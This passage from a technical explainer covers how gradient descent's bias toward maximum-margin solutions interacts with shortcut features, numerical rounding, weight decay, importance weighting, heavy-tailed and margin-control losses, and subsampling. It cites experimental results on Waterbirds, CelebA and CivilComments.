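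The better direction depends on the purpose. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) separates two tasks that researchers often merge: predicting a property and changing it inside the model. To predict the property, a probe needs a boundary that separates the two classes, which logistic regression is well suited to find. To change it, one needs the direction in which activations move when the property changes. In the example, the direction for prediction is perpendicular to the unrelated feature, and the direction for changing the property is (1, 0). *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies the same distinction. It uses the plain difference in means to trace how a model forms a concept, but corrects that direction for the spread of the activations when it measures accuracy.

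Probes trained on the same activations can also end up at different distances from the limit. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) compares trained probes with a linear support vector machine fitted to the same frozen features, and examines how easily one can find counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that get a different prediction. The search for counterfactuals tended to succeed more often, and with smaller changes, on probes closer to the support vector machine. On handwritten digits, the correlation between the gap in average margin and the success rate was -0.97. The margin may not have caused the difference, but the distance from the limit was large enough to accompany a visible change in behaviour.

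### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can stop training before the direction has settled. The softmax in the cross-entropy loss divides by the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. For a confident prediction, a program typically rescales this sum to 1 + exp(-m), where m is the margin by which the correct class leads the others combined. If exp(-m) is small enough, the sum rounds to exactly 1. The program then computes a loss of zero and a gradient of zero for the correct class's score.

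Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) report in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that this happens at margins of about 5.5 for the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 for standard 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. A margin of 5.5 corresponds to a predicted probability of only 99.6%.

Suppose an example stops contributing altogether once its margin reaches the threshold. In the nine-copies example, gradient flow at 32-bit precision would then stop after about 6 million units of time, 4.4 degrees from the maximum-margin direction. With the bf16 threshold, it would stop 12 degrees away. Real programs behave less simply because the gradients for the wrong classes remain nonzero up to a margin of about 88.

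In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of rounding errors in small networks that learn arithmetic modulo 113. Such networks often fit the training examples long before they become accurate on new ones, a delay known as grokking. Without weight decay, improvement on new examples often stopped partway or never began. They found that it stopped when rounding began to erase gradients, which happened later with 64-bit than with 32-bit numbers. They note that such errors can end the margin growth that Lyu and Li proved for homogeneous networks.

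Prieto and colleagues also examined why margins become so large. After a network had fitted its training set, the updates pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. In a homogeneous network, a step along the weights makes every prediction more confident without changing any predicted label. When they removed this part of each gradient, a small transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps.

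With Adam, rounding can reverse progress as well as halt it. While the gradients are near zero, Adam's running average of their squares decays. If a few examples then fall back below the threshold, their gradients become nonzero again, and Adam divides them by a very small number and takes a huge step. In one of Barron and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, such a step cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With a loss function that avoids the rounding, the same network reached 85%. Barron and colleagues say that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training, so rounding matters mainly for small problems that a model can fit perfectly.

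### Weight decay

With weight decay, the weights stay finite and training never reaches the limit. On the four-point data with 99% of examples in the majority, adding 0.0001‖w‖² to the averaged exponential loss stops the ratio of shortcut weight to stable weight at about 0.36, so the early reliance on the shortcut becomes permanent. Without the penalty, the ratio under gradient flow falls past that level at about t = 2,800 and continues towards zero.

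In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a related result for linear regression with the squared loss. In their setup, the label depends only on the stable features and noise, but the shortcut features are correlated with the stable ones. With enough examples and no penalty, the least-squares solution does not rely on the shortcut on average. Adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights makes it do so. The penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases this reliance, so tuning the penalty for ordinary accuracy produces a model that relies on the shortcut.

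With AdamW, the stopping point also depends on the stability constant ε. Barron and colleagues set the update to zero and find that, once the gradients are much smaller than ε, weight decay of strength λ acts like a squared-length penalty of strength ελ. Gradients shrink like exp(-m) as the margin m grows, so the margin should level off near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. In their corrected 32-bit runs, the final margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for ε equal to 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, close to the predicted 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. With a penalty as weak as ελ, the minimizer on separable data is close to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction. But these were tiny networks trained for 10,000 passes, and nothing suggests that a large model trains long enough to settle at this point.

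Weight decay can also reduce reliance on shortcuts by keeping a network from memorizing details to fit the leftover group. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. The best ordinary run used large values of both and reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%. Its best model came from epoch 13, when the loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and leftover groups. If every example had the same margin, that loss would correspond to a margin of about 0.7, at which even easy examples still have a substantial gradient.

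## Can reweighting, other losses or balanced data change the features used?

Importance weighting, a common remedy when one group is rare, multiplies the loss on each example by a positive weight. If majority examples outnumber rare ones 49 to 1, a weight of 49 on each rare example gives the two groups equal total weight. On separable data, however, gradient descent on the weighted logistic loss converges to the same direction as it does without weights.

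### Why the weights drop out

Giving an example a weight of 49 has the same effect as including 49 copies of it, and copies never change the hard-margin problem. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give this argument for whole-number weights in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*

The exponential tail extends it to any positive weight. Since s exp(-u) equals exp(-(u - log s)), a weight only shifts the loss curve sideways by log s. In the equation for the residual, the condition on a support vector with dual weight α becomes

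η s exp(-w̃·z) = α.

Raising s from 1 to 49 therefore adds log 49, or 3.9, to that support vector's margin late in training and leaves the other support vectors' margins unchanged. All these margins grow like log t, so a fixed addition of 3.9 eventually becomes negligible.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the limit direction is the same for all weights between 1/M and M, where M is any fixed number above 1. Their bound on the distance to it is of order

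(log n + D(p, q) + M)/(γ log t),

where p is the set of dual weights and q the set of importance weights, both rescaled to add up to 1, and D is the relative entropy. The weights change the constant but not the 1/log t rate.

D(p, q) is zero when the importance weights match the dual weights. Gradient flow from zero then moves straight along the limit direction, because ŵ is the α-weighted sum of the examples. For the signed examples (-1, 1) and (3, 1), weights of 3/4 and 1/4 make the first step point along (0, 1), the maximum-margin direction. Without weights, the first step points 45 degrees away from that direction. But finding these weights requires solving the hard-margin problem first.

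Updating the example weights during training doesn't avoid the problem. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study a broad class of methods that do this, including versions of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss. They prove that when a model has many more parameters than it needs to fit the data, these methods produce nearly the same model as ordinary training. Adding a regularization penalty doesn't help either if it is too small to affect training accuracy much.

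### When weights still matter

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed that the effect of importance weights on neural networks faded during training. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256, and tracked the share of test images it labelled as dogs. This share depended strongly on the weights early in training but had no clear relation to them after 1,000 passes through the data, even when 5% of the training labels were wrong.

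The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. Practitioners typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but with the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. An ordinary run would therefore end while the weights still affected the predictions.

The share of dogs is a coarse measure, so these results don't show that the networks had reached a maximum-margin solution. A linear classifier can take far longer to reach one. If a weight of 256 replaced the nine copies in the earlier example, the classifier would take about 7 × 10¹¹ units of time to come within ten degrees of its limiting direction.

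Stopping early preserves some of reweighting's effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026), a small network learned four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, it could distinguish the two common classes by step 40 but the two rare ones only around step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions more evenly, by about step 70. These figures are for the training images.

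Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain the order with a simplified model that uses the squared loss and treats each image's features as free parameters. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the model learns to tell common classes apart about √R times sooner than rare ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the two times equal but don't change the final fit.

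For shortcuts, the benefit of early stopping depends on how easily the model can memorize exceptions. On the four-point data, where memorization is impossible, balancing weights keep the shortcut's weight at zero throughout training. When each of 20 leftover examples has its own large noise feature, balancing weights also cancel the shortcut in the first gradient step. But the model then quickly fits the leftover examples using their noise features, so their gradients shrink and the majority's gradients increase the shortcut's weight. Under gradient flow on the weighted exponential loss, the model mislabels new leftover examples before the loss has fallen by 3%.

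A fixed penalty on the length of the weights also preserves some of the effect of importance weighting, because it keeps the minimizer finite. Byrd and Lipton saw this with weight decay, but not with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training without limiting the length of the weights. They object that the effect then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect faded on separable synthetic data and that a penalty restored part of it.

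When the data aren't separable, example weights have a permanent effect. Xu and colleagues show that these weights determine the finite part of the solution, which is the component of w in the span of the conflicting examples. In the earlier example with two copies of (1, 0), one of (-1, 0) and one of (1, 1), the first coordinate of w converges to log 2. Doubling the weight on (-1, 0) changes that limit to zero, although the direction of w still tends to (0, 1).

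Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate how large the weights should be when only the last layer is retrained, where the data are often not separable. Their theory covers two Gaussian classes and the squared loss. Let π be the minority's share of the data and δ the number of features per example. To give both classes the same error rate, the weight on a minority example has to be

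r + (r - 1) δ/(2π - δ), where r = (1 - π)/π.

The usual weight, the ratio r of the class sizes, is correct only when δ is close to zero. With a minority share of 20% and 0.2 features per example, r is 4 but the formula gives 7. If the class means lie two standard deviations on either side of the origin, the unweighted classifier misclassifies 9.4% of the minority and 1.7% of the majority. A weight of 7 makes both error rates 5.5%. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight can equalize them. In tests on CelebA, the weight needed was also larger when there were fewer retraining images.

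### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues trace the failure of importance weighting to the exponential tail and replace it with a power law. Above a chosen margin, their loss falls like 1/u^a for some a > 0. Using the theorem of Ji and colleagues on regularization paths, they show that the direction of gradient descent converges to the unit vector w that minimizes

the sum of s/(w·z)^a over the examples,

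among vectors that classify every example correctly. The weights remain in this formula, so they affect the limit.

The minority class may need a weight much larger than the ratio of class sizes. Suppose a = 1 and the signed examples are nearly perpendicular and equally long, as they tend to be in very high dimensions. The squared length of w is then proportional to the sum of the squared margins, and minimizing the sum of s/(w·z) at a fixed length makes each margin proportional to the cube root of its example's weight. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, each minority example needs τ times the margin of a majority example for the two classes to contribute equally to w. That requires a weight of τ³, or 1,000 for an imbalance of ten to one.

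Wang and colleagues prove that weights of about τ³ can make the error rate on class-balanced test data approach zero in problems where the maximum-margin classifier's error rate stays at 1/8 or more. One of their simulations has a million features and 100 examples, 91 of them in the majority class. A rough calculation for these sizes puts the maximum-margin classifier's error rate on the minority class at about 17%. With the 1/u loss and a weight of τ³, both classes have error rates below 0.3%.

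They also trained networks well past the point of fitting every training image. On an imbalanced set of cat and dog images and a small part of CelebA, importance weights made little difference with cross-entropy but helped with the power-law loss. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped more, with test accuracy up to nine percentage points higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

With a heavy-tailed loss, the weights affect the classifier, but someone still has to choose them. In the memorization example, with 980 majority and 20 leftover examples, the balancing weight is 49. With that weight, the 1/u loss gives almost the same classifier as the hard-margin problem, and the shortcut contributes 91% of a majority example's score instead of 92%. The classifier labels new leftover examples correctly only if the weight is above about 7,400. At about 33,000 it stops using the shortcut,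 and at higher weights it uses the shortcut in reverse.

### Different margins for different groups

In Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, the loss changes the margin problem directly. For an example with margin u, it is

s log(1 + exp(ι - Δu)),

where the weight s, the shift ι and the scale Δ > 0 can differ between classes or groups. At large margins, this is close to s exp(ι) exp(-Δu). The shift therefore acts like another weight, and both drop out of the limit. The scale does not, because multiplying the margin by Δ is the same as replacing the signed example z with Δz. The limit direction is that of the solution to

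minimize ‖w‖² subject to w·z ≥ 1/Δ for every signed example z.

Halving Δ for one group doubles the margin its examples must have. Kini and colleagues prove the result for gradient flow and for minimizers of the loss as the bound on the length of w grows. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* extends it to gradient descent with a separately trained intercept.

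In the memorization example, the classifier labels new leftover examples correctly once the margin required of the leftover group is about 12.4 times the majority's. It stops using the shortcut at a ratio of 26, which the 1/u loss produces with a weight of 33,000. For comparison, the rule that Kini and colleagues used on Waterbirds required a margin about 3.4 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

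The scaling has a drawback early in training. When all scores are zero, each example's gradient is proportional to Δ, so a small Δ weakens the pull of the very group that it is meant to help. A suitable shift can compensate for this. Kini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 passes, with ten runs per method:

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1% |
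| Shifts only | 70.1% |
| Scales only | 75.4% |
| Scales and shifts | 76.7% |
| DRO with cross-entropy | 75.2% |
| DRO with scales | 79.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the scales, as the theory predicts. The standard deviations are about two points, so the benefit of adding shifts is uncertain. DRO also helped. Its effect should vanish in the limit, which suggests that the networks were still some way from that limit.

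### Equal margins

Puli and colleagues propose losses that favour equal margins over large ones, an approach they call margin control. One of these losses follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin c and then turns back up:

ℓ(u) = log(1 + exp(-u)) if u ≤ c, and log(1 + exp(u - 2c)) if u > c.

The loss on each example is lowest when its margin u equals c, so the total loss is lowest when every example has margin c. A classifier that relies on a shortcut tends to give majority examples larger margins than leftover ones, and this loss penalizes the difference.

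In their linear data, the stable feature equals the label, so a weight of c on that feature alone gives every example a margin of c. If another weight vector also did this, the difference q between the two vectors would satisfy q·z = 0 for every signed example z. When there are fewer features than examples and both groups are present, the random noise ensures that the examples span the whole feature space, so q must be zero. Therefore, only the classifier that uses the stable feature alone gives every example the same margin.

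With more features than examples, there are nonzero vectors q that can be added to the weights without changing any training margin, and adding one can make the classifier use the shortcut. The solution then depends on some further preference, such as weight decay. If that preference is for the shortest vector, margin control may have no effect. In the memorization example, the maximum-margin classifier already gives every example a margin of exactly 1, even though the shortcut supplies 92% of the majority's score. The same happens whenever every example is a support vector, which is typical when features far outnumber examples.

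On the linear data where the logistic loss was still worse than chance after 50,000 passes, margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000. The logistic run ended far from the maximum-margin limit, so this comparison doesn't show that equal margins are better than that limit. A simpler explanation is that a loss with a finite minimizer avoids the logarithmic slowdown. Its gradient stays substantial until the margins are nearly equal, so the model can learn the stable feature before training slows.

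Puli and colleagues then compared four margin-control losses with ordinary training on two image data sets and one of online comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the range across the four losses:

| Data set | Ordinary, group labels used for selection | Margin control, same selection | Ordinary, no group labels | Margin control, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
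| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The first pair of columns shows results for the settings and stopping time with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels to measure. The second pair uses average accuracy over the classes instead, which needs no group labels. Every margin-control loss beat ordinary training in both cases. Without group labels for this choice, these losses also beat two methods that train one model to identify the leftover group and then another to correct for it.

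The evidence is limited, since each figure averages only two runs. With group labels, the standard deviation for ordinary training on CelebA was 9.4 points, about as large as the gain. Margin control also had more settings to tune. Because the classes were imbalanced, the losses used different settings for each class, which favoured equal margins within a class rather than across the whole training set. The networks also had far more parameters than examples, so the uniqueness argument doesn't apply.

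### Removing majority examples

Subsampling discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size. Unlike reweighting, it can change the hard-margin solution, but only if it removes a support vector. In the memorization example the majority examples are identical, so removing all but one of them leaves the classifier unchanged. But if the classifier has to fit every example separately, making the groups equal in size removes the shortcut, as in the earlier calculation. Subsampling also tends to remove the rare, extreme majority examples that favour the shortcut in Chaudhuri and colleagues' model.

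Byrd and Lipton found that altering the class balance by removing cat or dog images from the training set changed their network's predictions on test images, but weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. Wang and colleagues likewise found that cross-entropy on a subsampled training set competed strongly with the newer losses.

Subsampling to balance the groups discards data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so equalizing all four groups leaves 224 of the original 4,795. Puli and colleagues warn that models overfit more easily on such small sets. In the Gaussian model of Stromberg and colleagues, in the case with a 20% minority, subsampling gives both classes an error rate of 9.1%. That is barely better than the unweighted classifier's 9.4% on the minority, and well above the 5.5% that the best weight achieves. Weighting does better there because it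 uses every example and the data aren't separable, so the weights affect the solution.

Rebalancing can also work without discarding data, by drawing examples from rarer groups more often. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 77.7% on Waterbirds and 87.4% on CelebA for resampling, compared with 69.1% and 62.6% for ordinary training and 78.6% and 89.0% for DRO. Its comparison partly reuses earlier published results. If resampling only changes how often each example appears, it doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier, so the gains probably come from early stopping, weight decay or changes in the learned features.

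Park and colleagues' own method acts on the features directly. It combines a loss on the worst group with a penalty on the last layer's use of directions in which groups with the same label differ. It reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA but, unlike margin control, it needs a group label for every training example.
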